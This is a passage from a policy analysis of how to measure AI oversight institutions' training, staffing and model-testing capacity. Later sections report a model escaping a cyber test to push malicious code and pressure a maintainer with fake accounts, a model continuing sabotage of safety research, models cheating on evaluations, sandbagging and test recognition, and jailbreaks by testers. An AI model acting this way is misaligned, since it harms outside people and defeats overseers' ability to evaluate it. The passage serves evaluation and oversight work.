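Ho and colleagues studied cybersecurity training, for which there is much better evidence than for AI training. They analysed an eight-month experiment in 2023 on 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health. Phishing emails try to trick readers into clicking a harmful link. Each month the centre sent every employee a fake one and recorded a failure if they clicked the link.

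The centre randomly divided staff into five groups of just under 4,000. In four of the groups, people who clicked saw a training page. The page differed between groups, with some versions interactive and some based on the exact email that had fooled the person. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error message. Staff received the emails in different orders so that an unusually convincing email would not distort the comparison between groups.

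Training reduced the click rate by 1.7 percentage points on average. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people formally completed only 24% of them. The 1.7 points therefore measure the value of running such a programme when the results include people who closed the page or never clicked. They do not show how much someone would gain from reading the material carefully.

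The centre's separate annual course is closer to the AI courses above, because it was compulsory and online. In an average month, 83.7% of staff were up to date with it. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken the course and how likely they were to click. This does not prove that the course was useless, because everyone had to take it, and a permanent benefit would also produce no difference between recent and earlier participants. But a permanent benefit is unlikely, because in earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review, scores on security quizzes rose after training and fell back to their old level within four or five months. In one study the gain disappeared after a month.

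Among people given the interactive training, those who had completed a session were 19% less likely to fail later. Among people given the static page, each additional completed session was associated with an 18.5% higher likelihood of failure. This is probably partly because a person has to click on several phishing emails to complete several sessions, so the most susceptible people have the most completions. More careful people may also be more likely to finish the interactive version. Ho and colleagues think this is not the whole explanation, since people who finished a static session did no better than those who gave up on it. Their argument is reasonable, but the interactive version required people to answer every question before they could finish, so it may have selected for careful people more strongly than the static page did.

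Most earlier studies found larger benefits. Many took place in laboratories with volunteers, who often spent several minutes on the material and in one case 15. In some studies, researchers gave a quiz soon afterwards, when learning is at its peak. In others, they followed real employees and saw failures decline, but without a control group they could not tell whether people had improved or the later emails were easier to spot. Going by the UC San Diego figures, an organisation that sent the holiday email in January and the Outlook one in June would see failures drop by 29 percentage points even with no training.

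A study of 7,089 Korean organisations, which Ho and colleagues also cite, found fewer security incidents where staff spent more time on training. Organisations that invest in training may also buy better security software, so this correlation is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. However, the largest earlier study of workplace phishing training, which covered 14,000 employees over 15 months, found no benefit and some signs of harm.

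Reviewing an AI developer's safety report is very different from deciding whether to click on a link while busy with something else. Specialists who choose a 12-week course will also pay more attention than a nurse who has just clicked on a fake parking ticket. The phishing results therefore apply best to short compulsory courses for a whole workforce, which make up much of the training in the official totals.

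### When the count becomes the goal

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships in monetary policy tended to break down once the authorities tried to use them for control. Goodhart's law, as people now usually state it, is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Suppose that 1,000 of an agency's 10,000 employees choose to take an AI course, and that 700 of them can afterwards spot a serious flaw in a model's test results. The agency then makes completion part of everyone's annual appraisal. Now 9,000 people finish the course, many by clicking through it, and 1,500 can spot the flaw. The agency has gained, since about twice as many people have the skill, but completions have risen ninefold and the proportion of completers with the skill has fallen from 70% to 17%. These numbers are invented, but Indian officials may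 face a similar incentive. According to SuperKalam (2026), a study site for India's civil service exams, their appraisals now take course completion into account.

Goodhart's law is about numbers used as targets, but *Building State Capability* (2017), by Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, describes a similar problem in entire institutions. The book, which is about why reforms in developing countries so often fail, uses the term "isomorphic mimicry" for organisations that adopt the outward form of capable ones without being able to do the same work, much as some harmless snakes have the colouring of venomous ones. A government may copy another country's law and organisation chart because donors reward visible reforms, and the appearance of progress can then reduce the pressure to build real capacity.

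Counts of AI strategies, committees and signed commitments can have both problems. A government can publish a strategy without a budget, or set up a committee that has never changed a decision. A company can sign a safety commitment so vague that no one can tell whether the company has broken it. The Global Center on AI Governance found no evidence of implementation for many active frameworks, so a simple count would include many that may never have been put into practice.

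Copying a design that works elsewhere is sometimes a sensible start, because a new agency needs a legal basis and an organisation chart before it can do anything, and borrowing them saves time. But in its first year, a serious agency may look much the same as one that exists only on paper. Evaluators can tell them apart later from records of how many of a strategy's dated actions the government has finished, which decisions a committee has changed, and whether an outsider has checked that a company kept its promise.

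### Measuring skill instead of attendance

Training is still useful for oversight, particularly for noticing problems. An official who has never heard that chatbots invent facts may not question a false reference in an AI-written report. At least 76% of the Rwandan public servants who took the mandatory course are frontline workers, who may be the first to see an AI system treat a member of the public wrongly. Training many staff in the basics can make it more likely that someone recognises and reports the problem. Completion figures are useful for finding gaps, such as a department where hardly anyone has taken the course. Assessing a frontier model requires much deeper skills, for which an institution may have to hire specialists.

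A scored practical task would be a better measure of either kind of skill. An agency could give staff a shortened version of a developer's system card, with an important result removed or a claim added that the tests do not support. Assessors would count the planted faults each person found and the sound passages they wrongly flagged. They need the second count because someone who objected to every line would find all the faults. For frontline staff, the task could be picking out the wrong answers in a set of chatbot replies.

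The agency should repeat the test after about six months, using new material of similar difficulty, because the gains from security training had often disappeared by then. It also needs a comparison group. If it cannot train everyone at once, it can randomly choose which offices to train first and test the others while they wait.

Testing is manageable because the agency doesn't have to test everyone. A random sample of about 400 people can estimate the pass rate of even a very large workforce to within about five percentage points. Comparing trained and untrained staff takes more people. Ho and colleagues calculated that they would need 2,095 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a five-point difference. A small regulator could not test that many people, but it could test all its reviewers and look closely at the faults they missed.

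Test scores can become targets as well. If the agency uses the same planted faults every year, staff will tell each other the answers, and trainers will teach those faults and little else. New tasks each time, some of them unannounced, would make the test harder to rehearse.

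## How is technical staffing measured, and how much is enough?

An institution that needs more expertise than a short course can provide has to employ specialists. Outsiders usually judge whether it has enough of them by its budget and headcount. Both are input indicators and easy to misread, because figures for the same institution often cover different groups of people on different dates.

### Budgets and headcounts

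CAISSI's annual budget was reported in 2026 as both $10 million and $15 million, and both figures were right. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, explained the higher figure in May 2026, when it published an estimate of what the centre needs. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and the centre also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, or about $5 million a year. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, so ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), published in November, puts the budget at $10 million a year. The administration has requested $27 million for fiscal 2027.

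The UK AI Security Institute reported in mid-2026 that it had £66 million a year (roughly $89 million), about nine times as much. In August 2025 it had around 250 employees, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff. Comparing its total of 250 with another institution's technical team would therefore overstate its relative technical staffing by more than a factor of two.

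The EU AI Office has the most confusing numbers. Before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply quoted in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The larger figure covers the whole office, which also promotes AI innovation and works on international policy. In late July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, which is almost certainly the safety unit. The difference between 36 and "over 40" may reflect departures or different rules for counting people such as contractors. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times article of 27 September that put the unit at about 40.

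The safety unit shares enforcement with a regulation and compliance unit. Together they had 71 people at the start of August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If 36 were in the safety unit, about 35 were in the other.

*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July that the EU was adding 38 people to the office to monitor AI companies. These are probably the same posts as the some 40 new contract posts in the two enforcement units that Politis described, since the numbers, dates and work all match. The Commission expected those posts to become available during 2027, so the best present total is still "more than 140", and about 180 is a projection that includes the new posts.

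| Institution | Budget | Total staff | Staff closest to frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $15 million (fiscal 2026, including the loan); $10 million a year (November 2026) | no reliable count; the budget would pay for about 22 to 33 posts | no reliable count |
| UK AISI | £66 million a year (mid-2026) | about 250 (August 2025) | more than 100 technical staff (mid-2026) |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million (reported autumn 2025) | more than 140 (before August 2026) | 36 (July 2026) or about 40 (September 2026) in the safety unit |

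The estimate of CAISSI's size is based on the cost per post calculated below, and the centre may have more people if other agencies lend it staff. The figures in the last column are not directly comparable, because the British figure counts technical staff across the whole institute, while the European figure counts everyone in a single unit, most but not all of whom have technical backgrounds. The €46.5 million may be initial funding rather than an annual budget, since Transformer compares it with the £100 million the British institute started with.

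Announced posts can take a long time to fill. The European Commission planned an AI Office of more than 140 people as early as May 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*. In autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 and intended to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of at least 160. Months into 2026 the official figure was "more than 140", and a page on the Commission's site still gave "more than 125" in May. Forkast, a news site, later put the total at roughly 165, apparently by adding the 40 new posts to the outdated 125.

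New posts may also bring new work, and an office whose workload grows as fast as its staff is no better staffed than before. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the office planned to hire 53 people to handle extra responsibilities as the EU centralised enforcement.

### Comparing an institution with its peers and with AI companies

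The quickest way to judge whether an institution has enough staff is to compare it with a similar one. By this standard CAISI is badly underfunded, since it tests many of the same companies' models as the British institute on about a ninth of the money. But nobody has shown that the British institute is itself large enough. The institutions also have different jobs. The EU AI Office must enforce a law and has well over 100 responsibilities by Transformer's count, while the British institute has no equivalent law to administer.

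The Institute for Progress also estimates that CAISI would receive $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its budget on AI evaluation as Britain does. That looks too high. UK public spending is about £1.3 trillion a year and US federal spending about $7 trillion, so Britain's £66 million would scale to roughly $350 million. National budgets are a poor guide to need anyway, because testing a model takes the same number of people whatever the size of the government paying for it.

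A second approach is to compare the size of an institution's staff with the number of companies and risks it oversees. The Next Web points out that the EU's 36 evaluators must hold OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to account on four kinds of risk: biological attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. That makes 12 combinations of company and risk, with three evaluators for each. By September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which works out to about 1.3 evaluators per company.

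An overseer can have fewer staff than the company it oversees, because checking a safety case takes less work than building the model. It would be fairer to compare its staff with the people who test and secure models inside each company, or with the number of major releases a year. Even these comparisons will go out of date if companies automate their research, because the amount of work to check can then grow without changing the staff ratio.

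### Costing each task

The third approach estimates staffing from the tasks an institution has to do. The Institute for Progress listed what the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asks of CAISI, estimated how many people each task needs, and arrived at a budget of $84 million a year.

It assumes a salary of $195,200 for each technical post, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits and other employment costs, which gives $351,360, or about $350,000. Dividing its four published subtotals by that amount gives almost exactly 10, 70, 39 and 29 posts, so the subtotals appear to cover only staff.

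Support staff come next, at one for every six to ten technical posts. The Institute for Progress then adds 10% for overheads, followed by 10% of the new total for contracts and grants and 8% of it for computing. The table below applies these rules, with post numbers derived from the published costs.

| Item | Posts | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | 10 | $3.5 million |
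| Developing evaluations and standards | 70 | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | 39 | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | 29 | $10.2 million |
| Support staff | 15 to 25 | $5.3 to $8.8 million |
| Overheads (10%) | | $5.7 to $6.1 million |
| Contracts and grants (10%) | | $6.3 to $6.7 million |
| Computing (8%) | | $5.0 to $5.3 million |
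| **Total** | **163 to 173** | **$74 to $79 million** |

This falls $5 million to $10 million short of $84 million. Rounding cannot explain the gap, and applying the 8% charge to the contracts as well would add only about half a million dollars. To reach $84 million under the same rules, CAISSI would need about 184 posts, including 36 support staff, or one for every four technical posts, which is more than the stated ratios allow. The most likely explanation is that the Institute for Progress counted leadership or briefing staff separately from the support staff in the ratio, but its report gives no breakdown to confirm this. The total is also described as "up to" $84 million, which suggests that it is the top of a range.

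With all the additions, each post costs about $456,000. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 22 people, $15 million would pay for 33, and the $27 million requested for fiscal 2027 would pay for 59.

The number of posts is a matter of judgment, and it matters more than the arithmetic. The Institute for Progress based the number on conversations with evaluation organisations and on staffing at peers such as the British institute, so the third method partly depends on the first. It says research on hidden backdoors in models could absorb many more people before the benefits tailed off. It also estimates that a "limited" CAISSI, which would run basic evaluations and drop many of the secondary tasks, would cost $26 million. The same method therefore gives either $26 million or $84 million, depending on what a government wants done.

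The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. The annual range overlaps with that of the Institute for Progress model, but the two institutions would be different. The Federation's plan includes dedicated high-security computing facilities, whereas computing accounts for less than $6 million a year in the Institute for Progress model.

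The most often cited figure for Europe is at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended this number and found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Eight think tanks made the same request in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Neither account explains how Pour Demain reached the number, so readers can't use them to check it step by step, as they can with the $84 million figure.

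It is also unclear which current figure to compare the 160 with. AI Founders compares it with the 36 people in the safety unit, which implies more than a fourfold increase. But the compliance unit also helps supervise these models, and the two units together have 71 people. Reaching 160 from there would mean a little more than doubling the staff, and the 38 new posts would cover more than 40% of the increase. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had earlier called for at least 200 people in those two units alone. The office is some way below both targets.

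### Pay, vacancies and turnover

A headcount is weak evidence of whether an institution can attract the people it needs. Pay is the most obvious obstacle. EU AI Office job advertisements that Transformer looked at in autumn 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, with low taxes. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the maximum for US federal pay at about $250,000. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, and CAISSI's annual budget would cover only ten people at $1 million each.

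Public institutions can still recruit well from that market. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the British institute, which can pay more than ordinary civil service rates, and Simon Möller left Google for the EU AI Office. Some people will accept a large pay cut for work they think is important. The pay gap therefore indicates how hard recruitment will be, but an institution would learn more by recording how many candidates decline its job offers, and why.

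The EU office loses some applicants because recruitment takes several months and they take other jobs in the meantime, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer. Applicants must also be EU citizens, and the office is under pressure to balance nationalities. The British institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. This may help explain why it grew faster, though it also had more money and more freedom from civil service procedures.

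Staff totals don't show which posts are vacant, and one senior vacancy can matter more than a dozen junior ones. Applications to be the EU office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but that post and the head of the safety unit's were both still empty the following September. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser. The role had been empty for much of the time that the office was preparing to enforce the rules.

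CAISI's leadership changed even more often in 2026. In April a new director lost the job within days, according to ABC News. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has since also been its acting director. In October the administration was planning to move three more of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official said that coordination problems had made the move necessary. If the centre has 22 to 33 people, three is about a tenth of its staff. The effect on its work could be small if they keep doing the same jobs, or serious if they ran the evaluations.

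Turnover is harder to track among staff below the leadership. Transformer found from LinkedIn profiles that at least two people moved from the EU AI Office to the British institute in 2025. Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved in the opposite direction. Such moves don't change the two institutions' combined public headcount, and there are too few of them to calculate a turnover rate. An institution could publish the share of technical staff who leave each year and how long they had stayed, which would show whether it keeps people long enough to benefit from what they learn.

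A useful count of technical staff would separate people who have trained or tested large models from those with other technical experience. The EU parliamentary reply described most of the staff as having technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity skills are valuable for judging whether a model can attack a network, but less so for judging whether a developer's training method could have produced a model that hides its abilities.

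California shows what can happen without experienced technologists. A 2023 law required the state's technology department to list the high-risk automated systems that state agencies use. The department asked agencies in two rounds of emails, then told the legislature that there were none. *"Going Back to Cali" for AI Governance Lessons* (Siegel Singh, 2026) identifies several likely candidates from public sources, including software that scores unemployment claims for the likelihood of fraud. Some of the paper's other examples, such as a chatbot for students, may not count as high-risk, and two rounds of emails would be a poor way to compile the list no matter who sent them. But an experienced technologist would probably have questioned the finding that agencies used no high-risk systems.

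### Borrowed staff and emergencies

Permanent staff are only part of an institution's capacity. Other agencies can lend employees to CAISSI without charge, and a federal scheme lets universities and other organisations assign staff to it temporarily. Agencies can also pay CAISSI to evaluate models for them. The EU AI Office has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and can appoint some of them to evaluate a model.

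Borrowed experts are valuable for narrow problems, such as assessing whether a model's advice on a pathogen is accurate. But they leave when the assignment ends and take much of what they learned with them. Those who come from AI companies, or expect to return to one, can also have a conflict of interest. A count of available people should therefore separate permanent staff from secondees, contractors and panel members, and give the hours each group worked. Sixty experts who contribute two days a month provide about as much time as six full-time employees.

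Much of the case for borrowed staff concerns emergencies, when an institution needs many more people for a few weeks. The release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 created such a need. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, according to the Institute for Progress, and weeks later the US cybersecurity agency still lacked access to Mythos. The Institute for Progress suggests that the Commerce Department could pay for extra capacity from a fund that typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year. Even with funding, a specialist who arrives during an emergency may have to wait for a security clearance, an account on the right computers and permission to use the model. The best measure of surge capacity is therefore the time from a request for help to the first day of useful work. An institution can measure this by calling in a few people when there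 is no emergency.

The public evidence on all this is much thinner than the evidence on budgets.

| Measure | What is public for the three institutions |
|---|---|
| Pay | pay scales and job advertisements |
| Leadership vacancies | mostly press reports |
| Time to hire | a general estimate of several months for the EU |
| Turnover | individual departures |
| Relevant experience | a broad description of EU staff and the careers of some senior hires |
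| Secondees and contractors | the legal routes and the size of the EU panel, but no record of hours worked |
| Surge capacity | possible sources of money and people, but no measured response time |

All three institutions probably have most of the missing figures in their personnel records. They may have reasons to keep some figures private, since disclosing that a team of nine has two vacancies in biological risk would show an attacker where it is weak. They could still give totals to an auditor or a parliamentary committee.

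### Can a small expert team do the job?

One reply to these figures is that a few excellent people can achieve more than a large, mediocre department. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, told Transformer that it could act like "great startups within government". Some of the work suits a small team, because once specialists have built a good test, others can run it on one model after another. The Institute for Progress expects many tests to last for years before they need major changes. That may be optimistic, because models quickly master new tests, but reusing tests still saves work.

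The EU AI Office has shown that it can move quickly with few people. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. However, each additional company adds less work to writing the questions than to reading every answer, finding what is missing and going back to the developer. Christoph notes that the Commission's team for online platforms, which opened its first cases within months of the platform rules taking effect, had a larger staff and years of experience in competition cases.

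Small teams are also fragile. If 36 people divide their time equally among four risks, each risk gets the equivalent of nine people, and losing two or three specialists could stop work on one of them. The best staff are also the most likely to receive job offers from companies.

AI tools may let each evaluator do more. Evaluators often have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem properly or exploited a flaw in the test, and an AI system can search those pages far faster than a person. If such tools doubled the output of the EU's 36 evaluators, they would add about as much capacity as the 38 new posts, and could do so sooner.

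But developers have the same tools and usually get the best ones first, so the oversight gap could still widen. In 2026, the EU AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access even to some released models, including Mythos, so they couldn't test those models or use them for their own work. Evaluators who rely on a company's model to examine that company's products also need a way to tell whether the model has missed something.

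An institution could measure how much AI tools help its reviewers by letting half of them use the tools in a planted-fault test, like the one for trained staff, and comparing the two groups. Headcounts can't show this. If the tools doubled the reviewers' speed without more errors, a staffing estimate such as the 148 technical posts for CAISSI would need to come down for the tasks tested, but not necessarily for negotiating with developers, briefing ministers or deciding whether a finding justifies delaying a release.

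## How can one tell whether an institution can test frontier models itself?

Even an institution with enough specialists needs a developer to give it the model and a safe place to run it. Otherwise it has to rely on the developer's system card, where most of the evidence comes from the developer. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that the company ran most of the evaluations itself. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Anthropic released Fable to the public and gives Mythos, which lacks some of Fable's safeguards, only to vetted partners.

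An evaluation has six stages, and an institution could publish at least one figure for each.

| Stage | What testers do | Possible indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Access | obtain the model from its developer | days of access before release; share of major releases tested; depth of access |
| Secure computing | run the model where it cannot reach outside systems | results of attempts to break out of the test environment |
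| Test suite | choose or build the tasks | risks covered; share of tasks the best model still fails |
| Elicitation | draw out the model's full ability | computing budget per task |
| Analysis | work out what the results mean | share of test records reviewed |
| Report | tell the developer, officials or the public | days from access to report |

### From access to report

The number of days testers have with a model means little unless one also knows how deep their access was. Three days with the safeguards switched off may teach testers more about a model's abilities than a month with the version that customers use. For its tests of Mythos 5, UK AISI received early versions of the model and could read all of its written reasoning. Anthropic also gave the institute a non-public connection that showed how likely the model was to choose certain words. However, UK AISI called its results on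 Fable's safeguards interim findings from "a compressed testing window", and it was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

The share of major releases an institution tests is more informative than the total number of models it tests. The AI Security Institute reported research on more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, but readers can't tell from that total which important models it missed. In 2026 it tested Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 before release. Anthropic declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

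Secure computing became more pressing in July 2026. UK AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on, as was standard for its cyber tests at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted, and it has since strengthened its test environment and monitoring.

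How well the test environment holds up when the institution attacks it is a better indicator than a count of computer chips, which would not have revealed this weakness. The AI Security Institute had tried something like this in April, when it put an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw inside one of its sandboxes (closed environments for running untrusted software). Despite the precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its staff and a timeline of some of its research.

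A test suite has to be hard enough to distinguish between the best models. UK AISI's cyber suite includes simulated networks that a model must attack in a long series of steps. Mythos 5 completed one of them, "The Last Ones", in six of ten attempts. No model had completed "Doing Life", a similar network with some basic defences, though the best had reached step 21 of 23. These tests could still measure progress, unlike Cybench, an older benchmark that Anthropic has stopped running because its models now solve nearly all of it. A hard test can still be unrealistic. UK AISI's networks are small and have no human defenders, so success on them shows only that a model can attack weakly protected systems.

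Elicitation is the effort to draw out everything a model can do, for instance by giving it better tools and more time. Testers who do too little of it will underestimate the model. The AI Security Institute found that raising the usual limits on computing changed how capable agents appeared, how difficult a task they could solve, and how fast frontier models seemed to be improving. A report that a model failed a task should therefore state how much computing the model was allowed to use.

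That budget can be large. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about a month on 1,000 chips, for automated attempts to break the safeguards of GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $1.50 per GPU-hour, this one kind of test on one release would cost just over $1 million, about 7% of CAISSI's $15 million for fiscal 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that soaring computing costs and the pace of new models are putting pressure on evaluators generally.

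Scores also need checking, because models cheat. When the AI Security Institute reviewed its cyber evaluations in July 2026, it found that every model had sometimes tried to get the answer in a forbidden way. If nobody reads the record of a run, a successful cheat counts as a solved task. An institution could publish the share of these records that people or AI tools reviewed, and how many scores changed as a result.

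The time from access to report is easy to record, and it matters because a finding that reaches the developer two weeks before release is far more useful than the same finding two weeks after. But the measure can be misused, since a team under pressure to shorten the average could run fewer tests. The end date should be when the developer or responsible official received the findings, since publication can depend on politics. In June 2026, for example, the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments.

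### Owning a laboratory and producing findings

Test environments, software and computing contracts are inputs, and a government can now acquire many of them quickly. The AI Security Institute has published a playbook that describes the five layers of its evaluation platform, links to the open-source code where it exists, and invites other organisations to use it for "building their own AISI". An agency could install all of this in a few months and announce a national testing facility before it had tested any unreleased models.

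An institution can also produce findings without owning much. The red-teamers who tested Fable's safeguards needed access to the model and a good deal of ingenuity. Other work requires the facility, as the July incident shows, but its value still depends on how the testers use it.

A facility's output should be measured by the new information it gives people who can act on it. An auditor could review an institution's last ten evaluations and ask what the developer or the government learned from each. Reproducing a developer's test result would count too, because it gives outsiders a reason to trust that result.

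### Vulnerabilities credited in system cards

Developers sometimes name the outsiders who found a problem. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* used these credits to compare the two main government testers, UK AISI and CAISSI (then called CAISI). It reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISSI.

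The Anthropic card supports the British half of the claim. Within a few hours of getting access, UK AISI's testers developed a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that made Fable answer single questions about cyberattacks. About two days later, they had extended it so that the model sometimes carried out several steps of an attack, though not reliably a whole one. In a separate test, testers gave Mythos 5 the record of a task in which it appeared to have already begun sabotaging safety research. It actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% or less for three earlier models.

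The card's sections on outside cyber and alignment testing do not name CAISSI. They mention one unnamed partner, which reported that Fable complied with none of its harmful cyber requests. Even if that partner was CAISSI, it could not be credited with finding a vulnerability.

According to the security company Penligent's description of the GPT-5.6 system card, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks, which unlock most or all harmful cyber tasks, in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI reproduced the specific attacks and put fixes in place. Transformer's own reading of the card is that its list of vulnerabilities does not mention CAISI.

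CAISSI's absence from two cards is not evidence that it does no testing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, published in April, has sections on CAISSI's evaluations of the model's biological and cyber capabilities, as well as one on UK AISI's evaluations. CAISSI's evaluations measure what a model can do, and they may be done well without finding any vulnerabilities. Transformer also reports that CAISSI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the US government forced the company to withdraw it. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, the institution's frontier assessment team writes briefings and memos for US officials, so some of its findings may never appear in a card.

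When a developer credits UK AISI in a model's card with breaking a safeguard, that is strong evidence that UK AISI can break safeguards, because a developer has little reason to exaggerate the faults in its own product. But the number of credited findings is a poor way to rank testers. The developer decides what goes in the card. A tester with early access to every model will collect more credits than an equally good one that gets access late, and any tester will find less in a well-protected model than in a poorly protected one. The counting is also arbitrary, since UK AISI's attack on Fable could be counted as one vulnerability or two. The biggest problem is that nobody knows how many faults there were to find, so a tester that found three out of four would look the same in the card as one that found three out of 40.

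### Joint tests

When nobody knows the right answer, one way to check a tester is to see whether another gets the same result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the British, American and EU institutes, has run joint exercises partly for this purpose. The exercise that the AI Security Institute reported in July 2025 was meant to improve methods for testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The British and American institutes have also jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026.

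These exercises provide limited evidence of reliability because the institute's summaries describe what the partners tested but give no figure for how far their results differed. The two institutes jointly concluded that Kimi K3 trails the leading closed American models in cyber capability. Their separate measurements may have agreed closely, or they may have disagreed and settled the matter in discussion. Measuring reliability would require each partner to run the test alone and record its result before seeing anyone else's.

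Even perfect testers will sometimes get different results. Suppose a model's true chance of completing "The Last Ones" is 60%, and two laboratories each run it ten times. Their counts will differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so one might report five out of ten and the other eight. An outsider could mistake this for a difference in the laboratories' skill. With 100 runs each, a gap of 30 percentage points would almost never arise by chance, but long cyber tests are expensive to repeat.

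Agreement between laboratories' results can also mislead. Several national institutes use Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Common software makes results easier to compare, but a fault in the software, or in a shared set of tasks, could give every laboratory the same wrong answer.

The network has made more progress on principles. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reports that by February its members had agreed on several, including reproducibility and transparency. They were still discussing what information to share and how to evaluate whole AI systems, including the tools and safeguards around a model. A tester that follows the agreed principles should be easier to check, but following them doesn't show how many dangerous abilities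 it would miss.

### Proficiency testing

Proficiency testing is a well-established way to check whether medical and chemical laboratories can test accurately. An outside organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories without telling them what it contains. Each laboratory analyses it as it would a normal sample and returns the result. The organiser then compares each result with an assigned value, which comes from how the sample was prepared, from expert laboratories, or from the participants' consensus.

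A common score is z = (x − X)/σ, where x is the laboratory's result, X is the assigned value and σ is the standard deviation the organiser has set for the exercise. Suppose a blood sample contains 5.0 units of glucose and σ is 0.2. A laboratory that reports 5.3 gets a z of 1.5, and one that reports 5.7 gets 3.5. By convention, a score from −2 to 2 is satisfactory, and a score of 3 or more in either direction means something has gone wrong. American clinical laboratories have to take part in such schemes for many common tests, and those that fail repeatedly can lose the right to perform a test on patients.

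A scheme for AI testers could work in a similar way. An organiser would take an open-weight model and train a hidden fault into some copies, such as a phrase that switches off the safeguards. It would send each institute a mixture of faulty and clean copies, with the same deadline and computing budget. It would then score each institute on the share of faults it found and the number of clean copies it wrongly reported as faulty. The organiser would know how many faults there were to find, which is not the case with a count of credited vulnerabilities.

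The UK AI Security Institute has already run an "auditing game" to evaluate ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. A proficiency scheme would evaluate institutions in the same way.

Such a scheme would have limits. Testers may be good at finding planted faults, which are designed to be found, but poor at finding those that arise in ordinary training. Staff may also try harder when they know the organiser is watching, a problem that medical schemes share. The organiser would need new faults each time, as with planted faults in a staff test. Even so, if a team missed most of the planted faults, both the team and the ministers who rely on it would learn something important about its ability to test models.

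### Models that suspect a test

A frontier model can often recognise a test, and it could behave better or perform worse while being tested. The best-known figure comes from work that UK AISI published on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* and the accompanying paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

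In 96% of runs of a single test, the model considered that it might be in a test. It may have dismissed the idea in some of those runs, so the figure doesn't measure how often it concluded that it was being tested. It also doesn't measure how often the model behaved differently, or how often the idea comes up in normal use.

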